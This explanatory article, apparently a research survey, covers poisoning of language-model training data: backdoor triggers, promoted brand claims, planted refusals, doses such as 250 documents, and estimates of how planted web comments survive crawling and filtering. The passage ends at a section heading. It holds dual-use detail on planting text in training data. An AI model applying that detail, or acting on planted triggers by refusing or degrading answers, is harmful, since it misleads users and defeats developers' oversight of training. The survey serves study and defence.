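# Planted training data that makes a language model push a message or withhold an answer, and how to detect it

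## How planted training text can change a model's answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from a huge collection of text. Developers copy most of that text from the public web, and nobody reads all of it. Data poisoning means adding or altering text in this collection so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Planted text can make a model repeat a claim, recommend a name, or withhold an answer it should give.

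In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) examined 65 papers and found that researchers use "poisoning" loosely. Their review uses "data poisoning" only when the attacker supplies just text, which the developer then trains on in the usual way. An attacker who tampers with the training procedure and distributes the altered model needs far more access, and the review calls this "model poisoning".

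### How text becomes behaviour

Models handle text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. During training the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure checks this against the token that does follow in the document, then nudges the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) so that this token gets a higher probability next time. The quantity it drives down is

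$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

Suppose a planted sentence is "The most reliable office printer is the Calder", where Calder is an invented brand. If a model gives "Calder" a probability of 0.02 as the last word, its loss on that word is 3.9, using natural logarithms. Training on many such sentences might raise the probability to 0.20 and lower the loss to 1.6. The loss formula doesn't include whether the sentence is true or who wrote it, so a claim that a marketing department made up changes the parameters by the same rule as one that an engineer checked.

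Planted text also affects a model's answers to questions with different wording, because the model uses the same parameters to answer every question. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted examples in five of ten training datasets so that a model would treat any mention of "James Bond" as a sign of positive sentiment. The model then misread hostile sentences about James Bond as positive in thirteen datasets that were not used in training.

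### The stages of training, and who can write into them

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, describe it as trillions of tokens of uncurated web text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that anyone with a blog can contribute to it. An attacker does not even need to own a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, study an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages. This attacker cannot see the developer's code or data and cannot choose which pages the developer's crawler copies, so the comments may or may not end up in the training data.

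A newly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on a much smaller set of example requests and responses. The base model is the model before a given round of fine-tuning, so it may already have been fine-tuned in an earlier round. For example, the main base model in *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) is one that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

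Outsiders can poison fine-tuning data when a developer takes contributions from the public. Wan and colleagues point to one model whose fine-tuning data pooled over a thousand open datasets, and to a collection whose organisers encouraged anyone to submit. According to *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), about 10,000 conversations can be enough to fine-tune a usable assistant, and volunteers on some annotation projects can sign up anonymously. A few dozen bad examples have more influence in a set that small than among the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that placing text on the web is enough to attack pretraining, but that poisoning any later stage requires access to a later part of the pipeline. That is too strong for developers who take public contributions, though it seems right for a company that writes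 and checks its own examples, and Zhang and colleagues note that companies often vet this data by hand.

The next stage is training on human preferences. Typically, according to NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, people compare responses, a separate model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers also use ratings from ordinary users. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied attackers who can only type prompts and click buttons to approve or disapprove of responses, as any chatbot user can. These attackers cannot write the response that goes into training, but they can lead the model to state a falsehood some of the time and approve it when it appears. One of the falsehoods was that an imaginary animal, the wag, exists.

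To test the most this stage could change, Hillel and colleagues also wrote false examples directly into the feedback data, making up a tenth of its 2,000 examples. The model then picked the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed (63.2% before, 62.9% after). This result is an upper limit, from a model with 7 billion parameters and a share of the feedback that no single user of a popular chatbot could supply. Still, it shows that ratings can affect more than a model's tone.

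### What the attacker wants

A promoted message is a claim, name or preference that planted text makes a model express more often. For example, a chatbot might answer "Calder" more often when someone asks which printer to buy for a small office. A withheld answer is a proper answer that planted text makes the model refuse to give, evade or replace with nonsense. If a parent asks whether two common medicines are safe together, the model might reply that it cannot discuss the matter, or produce a string of random characters.

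Graf and colleagues describe much the same two aims: influencing a model's users through its answers and damaging the model itself. NIST calls these "integrity violation" and "availability breakdown", terms from general computer security. One attacker can pursue both, and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* used a single method to produce models that named a fast-food brand and models that politely refused harmless requests. How soon users notice an attack depends on its goal. They spot gibberish at once, but a polite refusal with a plausible reason looks like caution, and a brand name looks like advice.

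States are one kind of actor. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* mentions the pro-Russian Pravda network, whose mass publishing is an example of what researchers call LLM grooming. This means producing content in bulk for training data or for the search results that chatbots use. Sellers are another kind of actor, and they want chatbots to name their products. Protesters are a third, and they want the models to get worse. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make the two chatbots useless. A Reddit group devoted to the idea had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

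### What switches the behaviour on

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the user's input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Early experiments used meaningless strings such as "cf", which suit an attacker who intends to type the trigger personally, for instance to get past a model's safety rules. A common name also works as a trigger, and other people then set off the behaviour without knowing it. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that fails to summarise, translate or classify any text that mentions "Joe Biden".

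Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing when the tester does not know the trigger phrase. When Zhang and colleagues left the trigger out, they could not distinguish the output of models with a gibberish backdoor from that of clean models on the measure they used.

A whole subject or kind of request can act as the trigger. In task-level poisoning, as Sun and colleagues define it, the task itself activates the behaviour. For example, a poisoned model might include a place name chosen by the attacker whenever someone asks for a short poem, and leave it out of everything else. An auditor therefore has no special phrase to find or delete. Fendley and colleagues describe related attacks triggered by a topic. In one, the model answers questions about a politician as though the user had added an instruction to describe him negatively.

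Some planted behaviour needs no trigger. In what Zhang and colleagues call "belief manipulation", the model comes to rate HP printers above Epson printers, or to say the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, for every user who asks. The boundary with topic activation is not sharp, since a preference between printers shows only when someone brings up printers. A workable test is whether the request calls for that kind of content, as a question about printers calls for printer brands but a request for a poem does not call for a particular town.

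An always-on preference affects everyone who asks about the subject, and anyone who asks the right question can observe it, but a backdoor with an obscure trigger may affect nobody until the attacker uses the trigger.

### Things that look the same to a user

Many chatbots answer questions by searching the web and writing from what they find. This process, called retrieval, leaves the trained model unchanged. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports that a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. AdNews reports that pranksters got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Both reports concern AI search, so neither is evidence that anyone altered a model's training. A false answer that comes from retrieval should disappear once the false page is gone and the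 search index updates, whereas text used in training keeps its effect after its author deletes the page.

Official definitions of data poisoning can cover more than training data. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from the software-security organisation OWASP, includes tampering with "embedding data". Embeddings are numerical versions of text that search systems use to find relevant documents. NIST more usefully distinguishes between an attacker who controls training data and one who controls documents that the model takes in during use.

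Planted training data and retrieved pages can also work together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could plant a gibberish backdoor during pretraining and put the trigger on its own pages, so that any chatbot that fetches those pages produces nonsense. The retrieved page only sets off a fault that was already in the model.

Instructions hidden in an email or web page can also change a model's answers, without any planted training data. The model may carry them out when a user asks for a summary, because it receives its instructions and the material it should work on in one stream of text. NIST identifies this as the weakness behind many attacks. The effect typically ends with the conversation, as a security specialist explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, but if the assistant keeps a memory between conversations, a false item in it can resurface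 weeks later. An odd answer that persists for one user is therefore weak evidence of poisoned training, but the evidence is much stronger if a fresh account gives the same answer with memory and web access off.

Developers also restrict models deliberately. They train models to refuse some requests, and they write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A refusal to explain how to build a bomb, for example, is intended. A planted refusal can copy the same polite wording, which makes the two hard to tell apart by reading them. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* points out that a model's owner could also use planted training data to insert advertising on purpose.

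### How researchers measure the effect and the dose

Attack success rate is the share of relevant responses that show the planted behaviour. If a trigger is meant to produce gibberish, and 130 of 200 responses to prompts containing it are gibberish, the rate is 65%. The tester decides what counts as success. Fendley and colleagues also let the tester give responses partial scores between 0 and 1 and average them. For a promoted brand, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* measures the share of responses that mention the name, counting each response once even if the name recurs. Testers should compare any such rate with a clean model's. If Calder appears in 30% of a suspect model's answers about printers and 25% of a clean model's, only the difference of 5 percentage points needs explaining.

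The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. If a base model declines 10 of 500 harmless questions and its fine-tuned version declines 85, the rate has risen from 2% to 17%. The questions have to be harmless because correct refusals of harmful requests would also raise the rate.

Researchers often measure a model's preference between two names without having it generate answers. They write pairs of sentences that are identical except that the names are swapped, such as "Calder printers last longer than Marlow printers" and its reverse, and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the sentence favoring Calder is more probable in 14 of 20 pairs, the score is 70%. An even balance would be 50%, though the clean models that Graf and colleagues trained scored between 51.3% and 56.5%. The measure is sensitive but easy to over-interpret. A pair counts the same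 whether one sentence is a thousand times more probable than the other or only slightly more, and a user might never receive either sentence, so a score of 70% does not mean that the model recommends Calder in 70% of its answers.

Perplexity shows how improbable a text is to a model, and it serves to detect gibberish. It is the training loss from earlier, averaged over the *N* tokens of a text and converted back out of logarithms:

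$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{preceding tokens})\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues class a response as gibberish when its perplexity is above 100 according to a separate judge model. Four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 give a perplexity of 4. If each had a probability of 1/500, the perplexity would be 500. This test misses fluent sabotage. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, machine-written planted refusals had an average perplexity of 3.68, slightly lower than the 3.90 of the honest responses they replaced.

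The dose of planted text can be measured as a poison count, the number of planted documents or examples, or as a poison rate, their share of all the training data. Three hundred planted documents make a rate of 0.03% in a collection of one million documents, but 0.0003% in a collection of 100 million. Studies also calculate the rate from different units. Sun and colleagues count examples, so 50 planted ones added to 1,000 ordinary ones make a rate of 4.8%, whereas Graf and colleagues count tokens. Even a small rate can amount to a lot of text. At the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues use in most of their experiments, every trillion training tokens would include a billion planted ones.

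Anthropic and two British research institutes found that 250 documents were enough to plant one simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The attack's success did not depend on the planted documents' share of the training data, so a bigger training set did not protect the model by diluting them. This helps the attacker, who can decide how many documents to write but not how much other text the developer collects.

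## Estimating whether planted text reaches the training set

If an attacker writes 250 documents, they reach a model's training data only if a crawler copies the pages and the planted text gets through filters that discard most of the web. Anyone judging a model's exposure therefore needs to estimate the chance that text placed on the web reaches the training set, as well as the dose.

### How a web page becomes training text

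Most open datasets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It releases a new snapshot every month as raw page code, plain text and metadata, according to *CCNet* (2019), a paper on extracting usable text from the archive. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) reports that an average snapshot contains about 2.7 billion documents.

Developers who start from a page's raw code run an extraction program that removes menus, buttons and layout and keeps what looks like the page's text. The text then goes through filters, some of which are simple rules about length, symbols or repetition. Others are classifiers, small programs trained to sort documents by language or quality. Deduplication then removes copies.

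*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model whose developers published its training data, reports how many documents remained after each step of one such process. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 web crawl snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Rules and a language filter cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near copies left 9.8 billion, and removing long repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion of these, or about one in 80 of the original documents.

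That is a severe cut, but the developers designed it to raise quality and save computing time. Nothing in it looks for an attacker.

### The HALFLIFE estimate for public comments

Graf and colleagues, whose attacker posts comments on other people's pages, developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how much planted text would survive. It multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured}, \text{injectable})$$

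A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The added text is captured if it is still present after crawling and extraction. The last term in the estimate is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

For the first term, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot for signs of a comment section and found them on 3.4%. Working on saved copies rather than live sites, they replaced real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extraction program that Olmo 3's developers used. The program kept the planted text on 71.9% of the pages.

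They then applied Olmo 3's filters in sequence. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of what remained, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained after that. Multiplied together, these give 5.5%, and the whole estimate is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. The introduction to the paper gives 0.15%, but the figures in its body multiply to 0.13%. The difference is much smaller than the other uncertainties.

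The three filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they would have removed most of those pages anyway. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The English filter removes pages mainly because much of the web is in other languages, so an attacker who writes on English pages would lose far less at that step. All three filters also work on whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, and survival did not rise significantly. This is mildly reassuring about attackers who study public filters, though it probably also means that a comment's wording has little effect on whether it survives.

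### From a probability to a number of pages

If an attacker needs *n* planted documents in the final dataset and each attempt has probability *p* of getting there, the expected number of attempts is *n*/*p*. For 250 documents, the number that sufficed for the simple backdoor described earlier, this gives

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for a lower probability than they measured. They think automated commenting could produce that many.

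The 190,000 figure includes pages that turn out to have no comment section. Only 3.4% of the pages, or roughly 6,500, could take a comment, so a defender looking for traces of such a campaign should expect thousands of published comments rather than hundreds of thousands.

Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data pool, which is 0.067% (6.67 million of 9.97 billion documents). Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data had concentrated on Wikipedia and similar known sources, and they make the comparison to show that comments give attackers a larger opportunity. The comparison works as a rough indication, but the two percentages measure different things, and neither estimates how much planted text a real dataset contains. Wikipedia's share is a proportion of documents after filtering, while the 0.13% is a proportion of crawled pages before filtering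 and assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl, which nobody would do. Wikipedia's share also rises to 0.11% in the final training mix (4.24 million of 3.87 billion documents).

### What could move the estimate

Some comment sections don't accept comments from strangers. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that about 23% of pages with comments had a form that required no account. This proportion is approximate because the page totals in that count don't match those in the main text. Applying it lowers the inclusion probability to about 0.03% and raises the number of pages needed for 250 survivors to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would lower the probability further, but a saved copy of a page doesn't show whether the site uses either.

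HALFLIFE also leaves out timing. Its sample consists of pages the crawler had already copied, but a new comment gets into the data only if the crawler returns while the comment is still up and before the developer's cutoff date. *CCNet* reported little overlap in content between monthly snapshots, so the crawler is far from certain to return promptly. If it returned in time to one page in five, the attacker would need five times as many comments.

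Other considerations raise the estimate. It averages over all crawled pages, but attackers can choose which pages to target. Graf and colleagues expect attackers to have more useful information when a developer publishes its sources and filters, though how much this would help them has not been measured.

The choice of filters may matter most of all. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested the output of tools that opponents of AI run against crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves fluent text and code with deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with randomly generated prose. They ran this output, along with ordinary crawled pages, through their own reconstructions of three public filtering pipelines. These are the shares that survived:

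| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages modelled on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Almost none of the Poison Fountain text survives DCLM, though half survives another pipeline. DCLM rejects ordinary pages almost as often, so its low figure doesn't come from spotting errors. Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed failed a single rule about the form of words, and real technical documentation failed that rule even more often. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested a maze of their own and found that changing only the page formatting could cut survival under FineWeb from above 90% to almost nothing. An estimate from one pipeline, such as the 0.13%, could therefore be wrong by a large factor for a developer who uses another.

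Code needs a separate estimate. A public code-filtering pipeline passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files, even though human checkers found errors in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they examined. The filters offer almost no protection, but someone would first have to upload the code to a public repository.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the laboratory. They searched Common Crawl for eight addresses where Reddit users had disclosed that such tools were running. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three of them, only 14 of which came from Poison Fountain. It stored nothing from the other five, for reasons such as a block on AI crawlers or a page that appears only when a browser runs its scripts. They then looked for older Nepenthes pages in FineWeb, a released training dataset.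 Common Crawl had captured 36 such pages in two crawls, and FineWeb contained one of them. This matched their reconstructed pipeline, which kept 3.0% of such pages and so predicted about one survivor. However, a single page is weak evidence, and it came from a site that the tool's developer controls, not from a comment.

Outsiders lack most of the inputs needed to make this estimate for commercial models. Companies that run their own crawlers do not publish what they fetch or store, and Graf and colleagues accept that these crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in scope, frequency and filtering. An outside auditor can therefore only give a range for a closed model, and that range should span at least a factor of ten in each direction. The developer can insert harmless marker text into saved copies of pages from its own crawl, run its own extraction and filters, and count how many markers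 remain. This would replace two of the three borrowed probabilities with measured ones without putting anything on the public web.

### Why advertisements fail as a route

Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on advertisements and found that planting text in them fails at the extraction step. Advertising otherwise seems a better way to spread it than commenting, because advertisers buy space on millions of pages through automated exchanges and page owners do not approve each advertisement.

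Of about 1.06 million advertising slots examined on 330,567 pages stored by Common Crawl, nearly 93% were empty containers, which a browser fills later by running a script. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts, so these containers have nothing to extract. About 7% of the slots could not be classified, a few held image banners, and none held a text advertisement.

Some crawlers do run scripts, so Graf and colleagues reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs them. Most slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held a frame from another company's server, whose contents browsers keep separate from the surrounding page. In 5.6% of cases the page itself contained text, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code, and advertisers had written none of it.

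The analysis excluded sponsored articles and advertisements that a site's own staff place on the page. These can be ordinary text, which a crawler would copy like any other. Each one needs the publisher's agreement, which makes them hard to use on a large scale, but a defender shouldn't ignore them just because they are advertising.

### What survives when a model rewrites the corpus

Some developers have a language model rephrase crawled pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This filters out some planted text well but is weak against the rest. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of planted text into pages that had already passed every other filter, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

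Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with nonsense, survived in 1.2% of the pages. Word-for-word repetitions of a question, meant to make a model repeat its instructions, survived in 1.0%. But claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. The rewriting model was instructed to keep the meaning of the text, so it often kept false claims written in fluent English.

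The fourth kind combined a trigger with an unsafe answer. The unsafe content survived in 70.0% of the pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so rewriting usually broke the link between them that a backdoor needs. Rewriting training data therefore reduces the risk from backdoors with odd trigger strings, but does little to reduce the risk from promoted messages. The test measured only whether the claim was still on the page, not whether a model trained on the paraphrase would adopt it. A claim rewritten as encyclopedic prose may look more credible than it did in a comment.

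### Expired domains and frozen snapshots

Before anyone had estimated how much planted text survives filtering, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could get text into a dataset without guessing which pages it would include, and found two weaknesses (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 2023).

Several large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, a stranger can buy the name and serve something else from the same address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $1,000 would buy control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. They bought some lapsed domains, served only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker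 could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

The second attack affects datasets that consist of periodic copies. Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so attackers could time their edits to be included. Carlini and colleagues used the public edit history, without editing any article, to estimate that malicious edits could have entered the snapshot in 6.5% of English articles. They didn't expect anyone to reach that figure, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans offenders.

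Maintainers have since dealt with the first weakness better than the second. To detect whether the file at a link has changed, a dataset can include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download program. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A user who enforced the check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, most of which had presumably changed for innocent reasons. Three large datasets that appeared after the warning came without hashes.

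LAION (2024) reissued one of the largest image collections to remove links to suspected child abuse images. The change was unrelated to poisoning. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, each entry in the new edition includes a hash of the image file as well as its address, so users can check whether a downloaded file matches the one listed.

The foundation that runs Wikipedia began publishing its snapshots from a new system in January 2026 and cut the schedule from twice a month to once (Wikimedia, 2026). It described the new files as more stable, and its stated aims in an earlier planning document, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, were to guarantee service levels and retire the old system. Neither source mentions poisoning. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but a monthly snapshot can be just as predictable as a fortnightly one. Carlini and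 colleagues had recommended copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until trusted moderators had reviewed recent edits, but Wikimedia's account of the change includes neither step.

Hashes would not help with planted comments. A matching hash shows that a file is the same one the maintainer saw, so if the page already contained planted text when the crawler first arrived, the hash will still match. Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted earlier version to compare against.

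### Why smaller languages are more exposed

Web crawls contain little text in many languages. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes this problem for Hindi and reports a collection of 83 million documents, assembled with considerable effort. Olmo 3's pool of English web pages is more than a hundred times larger. A thousand surviving planted pages would be one in 83,000 of the Hindi documents and about one in 10 million of the English ones. This difference may not matter for a backdoor, because the 250-document result did not depend on the planted documents' share of the training data. The share matters more for a promoted message, because the message competes with honest text on the same subject, and there may be very little of that text in a smaller language.

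When Carlini and colleagues repeated their snapshot analysis on 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, 22 proved easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller editions take less time to copy and their timing is steadier. The median estimate of the share of articles that could be poisoned was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. The Spanish, Danish and Italian editions were close to the English one. Editions with few moderators may also be more vulnerable because a bad edit is likely to stay up longer. Datasets in these languages also rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English datasets do.

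Nobody has yet published a HALFLIFE estimate for a language other than English. The 0.13% figure doesn't apply to other languages because it includes a filter that removes non-English text. Graf and colleagues raise the concern about smaller languages but don't measure it. A developer working in Hindi or Slovene would have to repeat the count with pages in that language and the developer's own filters.

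Publishing training data can help both people who plant text and people who look for it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that an outsider can analyse an open dataset to find which languages have the least text. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could search FineWeb and find the Nepenthes page only because the dataset is public.

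## How many planted documents make a model fail on a phrase

The figure of 250 documents comes from the largest experiment on poisoning pretraining data as of October 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models on text that included a few planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no fine-tuning. It is also the crudest form of withheld answer, since the user asks a sensible question and gets nothing usable.

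Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage means more planted documents. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They asked whether a fixed number of documents would work instead. More clean text might dilute the planted text, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, so the answer wasn't obvious.

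### The 72 models

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget. The smallest therefore received 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount, for eight combinations of model size and data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each dataset and repeated every setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

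Each planted document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Training on these documents makes the model more likely to produce random tokens after the trigger.

To measure the effect, they took 300 text excerpts that weren't in the training data and had each model continue them, once unchanged and once with the trigger added at the end. They then subtracted the perplexity of the normal continuations from that of the triggered ones. If the normal continuations average 20 and the triggered ones 320, the rise is 300. They counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded by then. The rise is an average, not an attack success rate, so a rise of 200 could mean moderate damage to every response or severe damage to some.

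### 250 documents worked at every size and 100 at none

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

For the largest and smallest models, the planted share of the training data is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\% \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\%$$

The approximate rises below come from charts that Anthropic published with the paper and are for models trained on the usual amount of data with 250 planted documents.

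| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack doesn't get weaker as the planted share falls about 22-fold from the top row to the bottom. If anything, it affected the smallest model least. With 500 planted documents, the four model sizes gave similar results, with final rises between about 355 and 460. Doubling the number of planted documents made the models fail earlier in training but didn't make the gibberish much worse.

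The lower of the two doses that worked was 250 documents, but the minimum may be lower, because Souly and colleagues tested no dose between 100 and 250. In the 500-document runs, perplexity started to climb about a quarter of the way through training, when the models had seen around 125 planted documents. In the 100-document runs, perplexity never climbed. The threshold for these models is therefore probably between 100 and 250. The smallest model began to fail only after seeing about three quarters of its 250 documents, so 150 might not have been enough for it.

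### Why the count matters more than the share

The comparison across sizes is limited because the larger models also train on more clean text. The extra clean text might dilute the attack while the larger models' faster learning roughly makes up for it. The runs on half and double the usual amount of data test dilution better because they hold model size fixed. The 600-million-parameter model began to fail after a similar number of planted documents in all three cases, though these cover only a fourfold range of clean text.

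Souly and colleagues could test a much wider range in fine-tuning, where each run is cheap. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer English questions in German when a trigger was present. The datasets contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. In each, the attack success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 planted examples. They fitted a curve to these runs:

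$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number of planted ones. The printed constants are too rough to use for prediction, because they put an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 planted examples, and the actual runs needed more. The curve's shape is more informative. Increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the *β* needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that slightly different data could have produced a different equation.

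The number of planted examples an attacker needs also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the parameters. In the 1,000-example version of the same task, changing the learning rate changed the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The planted behaviour matters too. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments in which a model learned to carry out a hidden harmful action, and again found that success depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the dataset. But the model didn't learn the behaviour from fewer than 750 planted examples, even when they made up nearly half the dataset. Close to that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

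Dilution probably does so little because the trigger hardly ever appears in the clean text, so even billions of ordinary sentences give the model almost no examples of normal text following it. If so, a common name would probably be harder to plant as a trigger, because the clean data would include many pages where sensible text follows the name. The pretraining experiments didn't test a common name.

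An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything gets no such protection from dilution. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data containing various shares of corrupted text, with no trigger, and measured how much their perplexity on clean text increased. The damage approximately followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

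where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, *ε* is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the runs, which shift with model size and training time. If *a* were 0.5, for example, ten times as much clean text would cut the damage about threefold. So the poison rate is the right measure for an activist who hopes to degrade a whole model, and the poison count is the better one for someone who wants it to fail on a rare phrase.

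### A second behaviour, and a puzzle about batches

Gibberish might be a special case, since the model only has to learn to stop writing coherently. Souly and colleagues therefore repeated the pretraining test with a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they took a published copy of the open model Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) from halfway through its pretraining and resumed training from there. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of planted documents again had similar attack success rates.

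The exception was the share of planted documents in each batch. A model processes its training data in batches and updates its parameters once after each batch. When planted documents made up half of a batch rather than a tenth, it took more of them to make the backdoor work. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include planted text. Spreading a hundred planted documents across a hundred batches lets them contribute to a hundred updates instead of one.

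Crowding like this is unlikely on the open web. A Pythia batch holds about 2.1 million tokens, so 260 billion tokens would fill about 124,000 batches. If 250 documents were scattered among them, each would nearly always be the only one in its batch.

The hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, though. In another test, Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from halfway and from near the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of planted documents. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, however much clean text they had seen before. Four batches contain 4,096 documents, many more than the 250 that were enough for gibberish. It seems that a model can learn a backdoor in fewer updates when each batch contains many more planted documents, but it then needs more of them in total.

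In fine-tuning, however, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting planted examples with clean ones can strengthen their effect. One of its experiments trained a model on 500 planted and 100,000 clean examples and varied only the batch size. Small batches spread the planted examples over more updates, so the hypothesis predicts that they should work better. But the model never gave the planted German response at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, while at 256 the rate reached 24% in two of three runs. The clean examples were sequences of numbers, though, and the planted behaviour disappeared when general instructions replaced all of them. This result can't safely be applied to web text, but it is a good reason not to assume that only the number of planted examples matters.

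### How the backdoor fades

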